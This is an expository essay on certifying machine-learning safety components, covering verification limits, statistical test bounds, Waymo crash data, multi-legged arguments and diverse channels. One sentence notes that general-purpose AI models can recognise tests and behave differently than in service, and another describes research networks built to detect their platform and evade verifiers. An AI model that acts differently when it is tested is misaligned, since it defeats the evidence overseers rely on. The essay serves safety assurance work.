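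In principle, a single proof could cover every entry, with the precondition "the image shows a person in the danger zone" and the postcondition "the network reports a person". But someone would have to write the precondition as a formula over 10,000 pixel values. A correct formula would itself be a perfect person detector, and the factory could install it in place of the network. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty for runways, whose appearance changes with weather and light.

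Researchers have tried to get round this by putting an image generator in front of the network. In a competition example about a taxiing aircraft, the generator receives the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. It draws the camera image from these, and a second network steers by the image. The verifier treats the two networks as one with only four inputs, so engineers can write conditions about position and heading. Several verifiers settled all 60 questions. With such a generator, the makers of the guard could write a condition about every position in the danger zone, and the proof would cover every image the generator can draw. It would not cover a person carrying a large box if the generator never draws one.

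Finally, the installed code may not compute the function that the verifier analysed. Most verifiers analyse networks using exact arithmetic, but computers round. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in single (32-bit) precision and 1 in double precision. The order of operations can also change a result. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function used in some networks, whose output never falls as its input rises in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in single precision.

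Szász and colleagues showed how serious the gap can become by building networks that detect the precision or order of the calculations on the computer running them and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested failed to give correct bounds for these networks as installed. An honest manufacturer would not build such a network, and ordinary rounding errors are usually small, so a proof that leaves a wide margin is still useful. But relying on that margin requires showing that the rounding errors stay within it. Szász and colleagues suggest that fixed-point arithmetic could make this possible because it allows a limit to be placed on these errors.

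### Simpler inputs, simpler components and weaker guarantees

Some of these difficulties disappear if engineers restrict the operating domain. In 2023 Cofer proposed starting with networks that take a few well-defined, bounded sensor values as input, not images. He thought such networks could qualify even for the highest assurance level if their developers followed a full learning assurance process and justified the absence of unintended behaviour. He did not expect complex networks to meet these objectives yet.

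The factory could, for example, replace the camera with four distance sensors. "If any sensor reads less than 2 metres, stop the machine" is a condition on the inputs, and a verifier can check it for every combination of readings. The verifier could also compute all the readings for which the network lets the machine run, so engineers could look for unexpected ones. If the system rounded each reading to one of 50 values, there would be 6.25 million combinations, few enough to test every one.

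But a rule this simple hardly needs a network. Cofer acknowledges that such applications have alternatives to machine learning, and that developers use networks to save memory or computing time. The factory might have chosen a camera because a distance sensor cannot tell a technician from a pallet. That task again depends on what the image means, which makes machine learning attractive and the proof difficult.

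Engineers can also leave the complex network unverified and prove something about a simpler component around it. Cofer describes a flight demonstration in which a separate component predicted where the plans from a network and a backup planner would take the aircraft, then selected one of the plans. For the machine guard, engineers could prove that a timer stops the machine whenever the network sends no answer for a tenth of a second. The timer would not help if the network promptly reported that the zone was empty while someone was kneeling in it.

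A third option is to accept a guarantee that holds only with a certain probability. Vidot and colleagues give its general form:

Pr(|*r* − *r̂*| ≤ *ε*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

In this formula, *r* is the network's error rate over all possible inputs, *r̂* is its error rate on a sample, and *ε* is now a margin between the two. The margin depends on the model's complexity, the sample size and *δ*, the chance of drawing a sample for which the statement is false. With no errors on the sample, an *ε* of 0.01 and a *δ* of 0.05, the makers can conclude that the true error rate is at most 1 per cent, using a method that fails for at most 1 sample in 20. Even if each error meant a missed entry, that limit would be 100 times what the factory allows.

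Some verifiers offer probabilistic guarantees for networks too large for their exact methods. These guarantees do not require a definition of a person in terms of pixels, because people can label the sample. Like any test result, the guarantees apply only to the conditions that the sample represents.

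## Product-based assurance through testing and field data

The makers of the machine guard could also estimate how often the network will miss someone in future by counting its misses in a sample of entries, without examining its internals. The probabilistic guarantee that Vidot and colleagues describe is a product-based inference of this kind, but it has to correct for developers having fitted the model to the sample. If the makers test one finished network on entries not used in its development, they don't need this correction, and the calculation is much simpler.

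### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the network detects the person in all of *n* test entries. If the entries are independent of one another and representative of real use, and the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this perfect score is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

This chance shrinks as *p* grows. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which it falls to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the limit is close to 3/*n*. The makers need about 30,000 entries without a miss to bring the limit down to 1/10,000.

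The 95 per cent figure means that a network worse than the limit would pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time. The probability that this particular network is acceptable is not necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the makers had reason to believe before the test.

A miss doesn't rule out the claim, but the makers then need a longer test to support it:

| Misses in the test | Entries needed | Measured miss rate |
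|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 10 | 170,000 | 1 in 17,000 |

The test also often fails networks that meet the requirement. A network that misses exactly 1 entry in 10,000 meets it but has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 entries without a miss. A network ten times better still fails about one time in four. If the makers plan for 47,000 entries and permit one miss, the better network passes 92 per cent of the time. However, they have to choose the rule in advance. If they plan for 30,000 entries, see one miss and only then extend the test to 47,000, a network that only just meets the requirement passes almost 8 per cent of the time instead of 5.

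The factory allows for 10 entries per machine per year, so 100 machines would need 30 years to produce 30,000 real entries. The makers will have to stage entries instead. At one a minute, that takes 500 hours, which is expensive but possible.

### One failure in a billion hours

Other systems have much stricter targets. The most critical equipment in airliners is usually allowed at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If a system works continuously and fails at a constant rate *λ*, its chance of surviving *T* hours is e^(−*λT*), which falls to 5 per cent when *λT* is about 3. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the equipment meets its target, engineers would therefore have to watch it run for about three billion hours, or 342,000 years, without a failure.

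Two papers from 1993 examined whether this problem can be avoided. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. They calculated that a system that only just met this target would run for over a million years on average before its first failure if one copy were tested, and that testing 10,000 copies would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

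They also considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that developers find and repair. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. The system's estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testers find the frequent faults first, and the rare ones that remain take longer to appear, and repairing them improves the system less.

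Littlewood and Strigini also approached the problem with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. An observer who starts with no useful knowledge and sees *t* hours without a failure should give even odds that the system will run for another *t* hours without one. This observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours to give even odds on a billion more. Someone who wants even odds on a million hours but can test for only a thousand must essentially believe before the test begins that the system will run for a million hours without failing.

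Building several versions of the program and combining their outputs by vote doesn't solve the problem either. The calculation that predicts an extremely reliable system from moderately reliable versions assumes that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that no practical experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini add that independence is doubtful because some inputs are difficult for every version.

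This does not rule out extremely reliable systems. Littlewood and Strigini point to American telephone switches that, before a large outage in 1990, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. But such reliability is hard to confirm until many copies have been in service for a long time. This also limits the approach that Wassyng and colleagues prefer, since no feasible test of the product can demonstrate the required reliability for the most critical systems.

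Engineers have drawn opposite conclusions from these arguments. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe one group that rejects failure probabilities for software because they encourage self-delusion, and another that cites the infeasibility of validating them to defend approving aircraft software without them. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions. They argue that if an honest calculation shows that nobody has good grounds for confidence in a system, the people deciding whether to use it should know. Those people may still accept a less demanding target at first, but they should do so openly, as a decision about risk.

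Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although others often attribute figures such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands to them. The limit depends on the system and on what its owners can afford. Faster computers have extended it by making very long simulated tests practical, but engineers must then check whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

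The machine guard is easier to test because it rarely has to act. With 10 entries a year and 1 miss allowed in 10,000, it is allowed to fail about once in 9 million hours. That rate is close to 10⁻⁷ per hour, where Butler and Finelli's "ultrareliable" region begins, but each hour of staged entries covers six years of normal use. Butler and Finelli recognise this exception. They calculate that a test lasting over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second would take 16 days for one that receives a single input a month, if each input took a tenth of a second to test. They warn that slow systems usually need longer than that for each input, and testers also have to check the answers.

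### Volunteers, repeated entries and wrong labels

The bound of 3/*n* is valid only if its assumptions hold. Suppose the makers hire 100 volunteers and each enters the zone 300 times, for 30,000 entries in total. Suppose also that 1 person in 1,000 has a build or a way of moving that the network never recognises, and that it always detects everyone else. The true miss rate is then 1 in 1,000, ten times the permitted rate. But there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the 100 volunteers is such a person, in which case the test shows no misses. For differences between people, the sample size is 100 rather than 30,000, so the bound is about 3 per cent. The same reasoning applies to days, lighting conditions and cameras, so a new volunteer can provide more evidence than another 300 entries by an existing one.

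Volunteers may also behave differently from technicians, because they know that someone is watching and don't have a broken machine to worry about. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from measurements in another, because nobody could say how much more demanding one environment was than the other. The component must also behave the same in a test as in service. This is a reasonable assumption for the guard's network, but less so for general-purpose AI models that can recognise tests.

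Finally, testers need to know the right answer for every entry. If a labeller overlooks a half-hidden person in a dim picture and the network does too, the test counts a miss as a success. The two mistakes are likely to coincide because the same pictures are hard for both. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) therefore includes label errors in the calculation. In its example, a car may miss at most 2 stop signs in 1,000, and the developers want 99.99 per cent confidence that it meets this limit. With 100,000 correctly labelled test images, they must observe fewer than 149 misses. If 1 label in 1,000 may be wrong, Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a miss, so the developers must observe fewer than 64.

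Kläs and colleagues treat use outside the operating domain in a similar way. They assume that the component always fails there, since nobody can test everything outside the domain. In their example, the developers have tested the car for German roads, but 1 use in 2,000 may take place elsewhere, such as in France. Together, the two corrections lower the failure rate that the test has to demonstrate from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Both are pessimistic, but they require the developers to quantify their doubts about data quality and justify the figures.

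For the machine guard, a hidden label error in 1 entry out of 20,000 would use up half the permitted miss rate and double the test to about 60,000 entries. At 1 error in 10,000, no test could be long enough. Staged entries help because the makers can record when each volunteer crosses the line, for instance with a light beam, instead of relying on someone looking at the pictures.

### Weighting results by the operational profile

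An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Suppose the guard misses 1 upright person in 100,000 and 1 kneeling person in 2,000. If 10 per cent of entries involve kneeling, the overall rate is

0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/2,000 ≈ 1/17,000

and the guard meets its target. If the factory installs a machine with a floor-level hatch and the share of kneeling entries rises to 30 per cent, the rate becomes about 1 in 6,400 and the guard no longer meets it. The network is the same in both cases. Because the makers have a separate rate for each posture, they can calculate the effect of the new profile without repeating the test.

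Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply this idea on a much finer scale:

1. They divide the input space into small cells. In the image collections they rely on, inputs with different correct labels lie at least a certain distance apart. They make each cell smaller than this distance and assume that everything inside it has the same correct label.
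2. They estimate from operational data how likely the next input is to fall into each cell.
3. They try many slightly altered inputs in each cell and measure the share that the network gets wrong.
4. They multiply each cell's error rate by its probability and add up the results.

If *w* is a cell's probability and *q* its error rate, the estimate for *m* cells is

*w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*q*ₘ

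The third step connects local robustness, which formal proof tools also examine, to a failure rate in use. In a small example, Dong and colleagues take a network that sorts points in a square into two classes, and divide the square into 62,500 cells. The average error rate over all cells is 0.30 per cent, but the estimate rises to 0.49 per cent when each cell is weighted by how common its inputs are, because most errors occur near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also common.

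The network's error rate on ordinary test points is 1.8 per cent, nearly four times the weighted estimate. If those points were representative of actual use, both figures would estimate the same quantity. The upper limit at 97.5 per cent confidence differs from the weighted estimate only in the sixth decimal place, so it cannot explain the gap.

The method's labelling assumption may contribute to such gaps. Most cells contain no labelled example, so Dong and colleagues treat the network's majority answer in those cells as correct. Where the network is consistently wrong, the method counts its mistakes as successes. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and suggest paying people to label more cells if the network may perform very badly in some regions. For the guard, a posture that was never photographed could be such a region.

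Images also have far too many cells to examine. Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers (eight for the camera of a simulated underwater vehicle), estimate the profile from these, and test a random selection of regions. This gives an error rate per image, so the guard's makers would still have to work out how errors in single frames combine into a missed entry.

### Using earlier evidence conservatively

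The zero-failure bound leaves out anything the makers knew before the test. A Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution for the miss rate, which few people can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the makers state only one or two beliefs that they can defend, then calculate with the least favourable distribution that fits them.

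Suppose they are 90 per cent confident, before the test, that the network misses at most 1 entry in 100,000. In the least favourable case, the good network they believe in misses exactly 1 in 100,000. The remaining 10 per cent of their belief falls on a network just over the permitted rate of 1 in 10,000, since such a network is the hardest bad one to expose. If *θ* is their initial confidence, their confidence that the network meets its target after *n* entries without a miss is at least

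*θ*(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ]

The makers can use this to find how many entries they need to reach 95 per cent confidence:

| Initial confidence in at most 1 miss in 100,000 | Entries needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 32,700 |
| 80 per cent | 17,300 |
| 90 per cent | 8,300 |
| 95 per cent | 0 |

In the last row, the makers start out sure enough to need no test at all, so a reviewer must examine the initial belief at least as carefully as the test. The form of the belief also matters, because no amount of testing can raise the makers' confidence if they say only that they are 90 per cent confident in the target itself. In the least favourable case, the good and the bad network fall just either side of 1 in 10,000 and are almost equally likely to pass. A single miss in the test reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the good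 network they had in mind might have been one that never misses. To learn anything more from that test, they would have to state and defend a further belief.

One possible source of an initial confidence of 90 per cent is the record of earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a development method that has succeeded in all of *k* previous projects. If nothing else is known and the new project is assumed to be like the old ones, the expected chance of another success is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2), so eight successes out of eight would give 90 per cent. But success here means a guard that misses at most 1 entry in 100,000, and to show that for each earlier guard, the makers would need about 300,000 entries without a miss. Dong and colleagues likewise find that the prior knowledge such methods require is hard to gather for machine learning.

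### Driverless cars and human drivers

Field data avoid the problem of staged entries because they come from real use. The best-documented case is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven without anyone behind the wheel. It compares Waymo's rates for eleven types of crash with human rates calculated from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. According to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*, the cars had 96 per cent fewer crashes with reported injuries at intersections than human drivers, with an interval from 87 to 99 per cent. The study did not randomly assign trips to people and machines, so the comparison depends on how well the two groups match.

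Waymo has since extended the comparison on its website to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 per cent fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 per cent fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 per cent fewer |

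The operational profile also matters here. The human rate for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a comparison that ignored where the cars drove could be badly wrong. Waymo adjusts the benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars travel and excludes motorways. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes because people fail to report an estimated 32 per cent of them. Without this adjustment for underreporting, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent, compared with 82 per cent with it.

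The average combines very different results for different types of crash. For intersection crashes with injuries, the benchmark predicts 404 and Waymo had 15. For rear-end collisions, the figures are 169 and 88. Waymo produces these numbers itself, but outsiders can check its counts because it publishes the identifiers of the underlying crash reports, which it must file with the US road safety regulator.

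The published percentages imply about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, where the benchmark predicts 58. With so few events, the reduction is uncertain, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 85 to 99 per cent if the benchmark is treated as exact. Waymo lists the severity as unknown when a police report doesn't arrive in time, so three late reports of serious injuries would double its count. Even then, its cars would have had far fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts.

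The evidence about deaths alone is much weaker. American drivers have roughly 1 fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, a company would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars are no worse. If one occurred, it would need about 470 million. Even with no fatal crashes, the 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed study could only have shown a rate below about 5 per 100 million miles. The 271.3 million miles would fall slightly short even if nobody had died, and Waymo's published category doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries.

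It is reasonable to expect cars with fewer serious crashes to have fewer fatal ones, provided their crashes are as likely to kill as those of human drivers. But a driverless car could avoid nearly all ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills several people at once, perhaps when smoke drifts across the road. Waymo describes the figures as retrospective validation and says it judges its system's readiness by other methods, set out in its safety case. That judgement has to be made before the system carries its first passenger, when no such mileage exists.

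### When the makers retrain the network

Test results apply only to the version of the system that was tested. Suppose the guard passes its 30,000 entries, and a kneeling technician later has a near miss. The makers add photographs and retrain the network. Retraining can change every parameter, so a reviewer cannot limit the check to an edited section of code. The new network may be better at detecting kneeling people but worse at detecting people carrying boxes.

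Conventional software has a milder form of this problem. Littlewood and Strigini note that most reliability growth models assume that every repair works, or average out the setbacks, although a bad repair can do unlimited damage to reliability. They see only one way to become confident in a repair, which is to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused. If the makers of a retrained network cannot say how it resembles the old one, they have to restart their record from zero entries.

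Much of the makers' other work remains useful, however. The operational profile, the count of entries per year and the estimate of how often a miss injures someone don't depend on the network. The makers can run the new network on the 30,000 recorded entries in a few hours. If it misses someone the old one detected, they have found a regression. A run with no misses counts as a fresh test only if they didn't use those recordings to decide how to retrain the network or which version to keep. They therefore need a supply of new entries.

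Recordings are also less useful for testing a component that influences what happens next. The guard's camera records much the same scene whichever network is installed, at least until the machine stops. But a new driving program might brake earlier than the old one, and the recording cannot show how the car behind would have reacted.

The makers could also run the new network silently beside the old one, which stays in control. Let *d* be the chance that the old network detects a person and the new one does not. Every miss by the new network is either one that the old network shares or one of these disagreements, so

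*p*(new) ≤ *p*(old) + *d*

If tests show that both terms on the right are at most 1/20,000, the new network meets the target. The makers can find the disagreements without labelling the pictures, because they only compare two answers. But each term needs about 60,000 entries at 95 per cent confidence, and since either statement could be wrong, the combined confidence is only 90 per cent. If 1,000 machines supplied 10 entries a year each, collecting 60,000 would take six years. The method suits systems that act more often, such as cars.

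Regulators have begun to address updates, for example by approving certain changes to medical devices in advance. For driverless cars, a total of several hundred million miles may combine many versions of the software. The average across those versions understates how safe the current one is if the software has steadily improved. However, a rare fault introduced by the latest update would not show up in the average, and the company would need many more miles to notice it.

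### The same guard in a second factory

Suppose the guard has passed a well-designed test in the first factory, and the same company wants to install it in a second one. The new hall has skylights, and its technicians wear grey overalls instead of orange vests. The test measured the miss rate only in the first hall. To measure it in the second, the makers would have to repeat the test on another 30,000 entries.

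To predict the rate without a new test, the makers would need to know why the network succeeded in the first hall. The new overalls may make little difference if it responds to the shape of a body, but it may miss almost everyone if it responds to orange vests. Either explanation is consistent with the same 30,000 detections, so the makers would have to look for the reason in the training data or in an analysis of the network.

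## How far different kinds of evidence strengthen one another

The makers of the machine guard have a test result, records of how they collected their data, and perhaps a few proofs about the network. Together these should justify more confidence than any one alone, but how much more depends on whether a single mistake could undermine several of them at once.

### Two legs for one claim

A multi-legged argument supports the same claim by two or more separate routes. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, describe several forms. A British defence standard paired logical proof with statistical testing. The safety case for the computerised protection system at Sizewell B paired evidence about the design process with a direct evaluation of the finished system. In another form, two teams analyse the same evidence without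 talking to each other.

Each leg of the argument consists of evidence and the assumptions needed for that evidence to support the claim. Take the claim that a protection system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. In the testing leg, engineers run 4,603 demands without a failure, which gives 99 per cent confidence in the claim. They assume that the test demands are independent and resemble those in real use. In the verification leg, they prove that the program matches its formal specification and conclude that it has no faults. They assume that the specification correctly states what the plant needs.

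More evidence of the same kind cannot remove doubt about an assumption it relies on. Suppose a test would leave engineers with 1 per cent doubt about a claim if it were representative, but they are only 99 per cent sure that it was. Their total doubt is then roughly 2 per cent, and endless testing would still leave 1 per cent. A second line of evidence that relies on different assumptions can reduce the doubt further.

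Let *α* be the doubt that the test leaves when its assumptions are true, *s* the chance that the specification is wrong, and *r* the chance that the specification is wrong and the test's assumptions are false as well. If the claim counts as false whenever neither leg is valid, the doubt that remains with both legs is at most

*α*(*s* − *r*) + *r*

Bloomfield and Littlewood work through an example in which *α*, *s* and the chance of a false testing assumption are all 10 per cent. The test alone then gives 81 per cent confidence and the proof alone 90 per cent. If the two sets of assumptions are independent, *r* is 1 per cent and the combined confidence is 98.1 per cent. If *r* is 5 per cent, the combined confidence falls to 94.5 per cent. If *r* is 10 per cent, the testing assumption is false whenever the specification is wrong, and the combined confidence is 90 per cent, so adding the test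 to the proof does not increase confidence.

Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that independence is realistic. An engineer who finds that a test did not represent real use will suspect a wider misunderstanding of the job that may also have affected the specification. The guard's makers have the same problem because they used one list of features both to collect the training data and to plan the test. Both leave out people carrying large boxes, so neither can reveal the gap. A second list that other people drew up from accident reports would probably strengthen the evidence more than another thousand entries chosen from the first list.

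Evidence from one leg can also affect the other. A single test failure refutes the claim that the program has no faults, so the verification leg fails. The testing leg may still hold, since one failure alongside 6,635 successful demands supports the original claim with 99 per cent confidence.

### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, combine a verification leg and a testing leg in one Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain facts by probabilities. These facts include whether the specification is correct and whether the test oracle, which decides if the system's answer on a test demand was right, is itself correct. In one fairly plausible example, each leg alone leaves 12 per cent doubt, and the two together leave 4.5 per cent.

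With other starting beliefs, the combination does harm. The claim is again a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0 per cent |
| Successful verification | 96.6 per cent |
| 10,006 test demands without a failure | 99.96 per cent |
| Both | 96.7 per cent |

Successful verification increases confidence on its own, but adding it to the test raises the doubt from 0.04 to 3.3 per cent. The assessor in this example believes beforehand that fewer than 1 program in 100 is free of faults, so a program has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing verification against a correct specification. Littlewood and Wright assume, pessimistically, that every program passes against a wrong specification. A pass is therefore about 100 times more likely if the specification is wrong, so it raises the assessor's doubt about the specification from 0.04 to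 3.7 per cent. The assessor also believes that a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, in which case the 10,006 successes are worthless as evidence.

Littlewood and Wright consider some of these starting beliefs unrealistic, especially the near certainty that the specification is correct, and they take no position on whether real assessors would ever reason this way. The example is a poor reason to leave out a proof, but it shows that nobody can calculate the combined confidence from the two separate figures alone, because it also depends on how the doubts behind them are linked. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) treats probability as only one of four perspectives on confidence, alongside logical soundness, dialectical examination and residual risks.

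A suspiciously good test result can also lower confidence, even without a second leg. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, 17,921 tests without a failure lower the confidence from 99.6 to 66.8 per cent, because a faulty oracle becomes a serious alternative explanation for the perfect score. If the guard's makers expected a few misses in 30,000 entries and found none, they should check the scoring program, for instance by testing whether it counts known misses.

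### Why two failure rates cannot be multiplied

The factory could also add a second safeguard instead of a second argument. Suppose two networks monitor the danger zone, each misses 1 entry in 1,000, and either can stop the machine. Multiplying the rates gives 1 missed entry in a million, which is correct only if the networks fail independently.

Suppose instead that 1 entry in 100 takes place in near darkness, that each network misses 1 in 10 of these entries, and that neither misses anyone in good light. Each still misses 1 entry in 1,000 overall. Even if their errors in the dark are independent, both miss 1 in 100 of the dark entries, or 1 in 10,000 of all entries. This is 100 times the rate of 1 in 1,000,000 found by multiplying their overall miss rates.

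Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, the chance that both channels fail on a random demand is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ + Cov(*θ*₁, *θ*₂)

Here *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ describe how difficult each demand is for each channel, and their covariance measures how much the same demands tend to be difficult for both. In the example, the covariance makes up 99 per cent of the total. Engineers can measure *p*₁ and *p*₂ separately, but they rarely know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it.

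### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by considering whether one of the channels is perfect, rather than how often it fails. Channel A is complex and fails on a random demand with probability *p*(A). Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that its design will never cause a dangerous failure. For B, they use the probability *p*(B) that it is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand.

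The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B. Its computerised protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the system was perfect. But the hard-wired backup was simple enough that such a claim was at least arguable.

If either channel can bring the system to a safe state, the bound follows in five steps:

1. The system fails on a demand only if A and B both fail.
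2. A perfect B never fails, so the chance that both fail is at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. That chance equals *p*(B) multiplied by the chance that A fails, given that B is imperfect.
4. Imperfection is a permanent feature of B's design and has nothing to do with which demand comes next. Once *p*(A) is known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on this demand, which is still *p*(A).
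5. The chance that the system fails is therefore at most *p*(A) × *p*(B).

The fourth step would be wrong for two ordinary failure rates. If B fails on a demand, that demand is probably difficult, perhaps a dark one, and A is more likely to fail on it too. Avoiding this problem requires the pessimistic assumption in the second step that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

Suppose the factory adds a light curtain across the entrance to the danger zone. The network misses 1 entry in 1,000, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the curtain's design contains a dangerous fault. The bound is

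1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

This is ten times better than the factory requires. The makers also need only about 3,000 test entries without a miss, instead of 30,000.

The result is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99 per cent chance that the curtain's design is perfect, in which case the combined guard never misses anyone through a design fault. There is a 1 per cent chance that it is flawed, in which case the guard may miss as many as 1 entry in 1,000, ten times the permitted rate. Every machine with the same curtain would share the flaw, so a factory that buys one design for all its machines cannot spread this risk the way a manufacturer with many different designs can.

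The makers also have to justify the figure of 1 in 100. Littlewood and Rushby would accept evidence such as a formal specification, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without a failure. They consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but concede that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. In *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) look for support in the record of earlier systems built by the same process. If B fails even once during its assessment, the claim of perfection is false, and Littlewood and Rushby want the whole channel replaced.

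Both figures are uncertain, and Littlewood and Rushby cite a simple rule that combines them by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. If the makers are 95 per cent confident in the network's figure of 1 in 1,000 and 90 per cent confident in the curtain's figure of 1 in 100, their doubts add up to 15 per cent, so they can be 85 per cent confident in the combined figure of 1 in 100,000.

### What the product leaves out

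The calculation covers only design faults. Littlewood and Rushby set hardware failures aside because engineers understand them better, but a full estimate of the system's failure probability has to include them. If the network and the curtain both act through one relay, and the relay sticks on 1 demand in 50,000, it contributes twice as much to that probability as the design faults of both channels. A shared power supply could also disable both channels, for example if a dip in voltage freezes both computers while the machine keeps running.

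A wrong specification can also make both channels fail. The light curtain may always stop the machine when something breaks a beam, but a worker who reaches into the zone from above breaks no beam, and the camera cannot see the arm either. Neither the proof about the curtain nor the test of the network would reveal this if both are based on the same description of how people enter the zone.

The last omission concerns the assessor's beliefs. The derivation takes *p*(A) and *p*(B) as known, but an assessor has only opinions about them, and these can be linked. Suppose the assessor sees a 1 in 10 chance that the developers misunderstood how people enter the zone. In that case, the network misses 1 entry in 100 and the curtain has a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed. Otherwise both figures are practically zero. On average they are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. But the expected failure rate is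 now

1/10 × (1/100 × 1/10) = 1/10,000

which is ten times the product of the averages and leaves no margin.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by giving shared causes a term of their own. Let *C* be the assessor's probability that some common fault exists, and assume that the system then always fails. The bound becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*(A) × *p*(B)

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*, borrowing from a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. For the guard, this gives a total of about 1 in 50,000, which is still acceptable. *C* also limits how much better channels can help. If the makers improved both the network and the curtain tenfold, the product would fall to 1 in 10 million, but the total only to about 1 in 100,000. Beyond that point, effort is better spent on the shared relay and the shared description of the job.

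### Monitors and false alarms

A runtime monitor is a separate, usually simpler component that watches a learned component in operation and can bring the system to a safe state. Littlewood and Rushby analyze a design in which the main channel alone operates the system and a monitor raises an alarm when the system violates a safety property. The rate of undetected failures is at most the main channel's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus a term for parts the two share, such as sensors.

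Aircraft guidelines suggested in 2012 that a main channel developed to level C, together with a monitor developed to level A, could meet the requirements of level A. If regulators accepted such a combination, a learned component, which can currently reach only level C, could be used in a level A system.

A second channel that can stop the machine may also stop it unnecessarily. False alarms from the two channels add up, and they can occur at any time, whereas real demands are rare. If the machine runs for 4,000 hours a year and the curtain wrongly stops it once every 1,000 hours, there will be 4 false stops a year alongside 10 real entries. Littlewood and Rushby therefore multiply the rate of each kind of failure by the loss it causes and add the results. A false stop may interrupt production for a few minutes, or it may injure someone who is steadying a heavy part.

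The consequences can be far worse in an aircraft. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor treated any roll that fast as implausible data, so it registered a failure of a data bus, which carries signals between the aircraft's computers. This triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays. The roll was real, and the monitor had worked as designed. Proving its software correct would not have prevented the reset, because the designers had chosen a poor sign of a failed bus.

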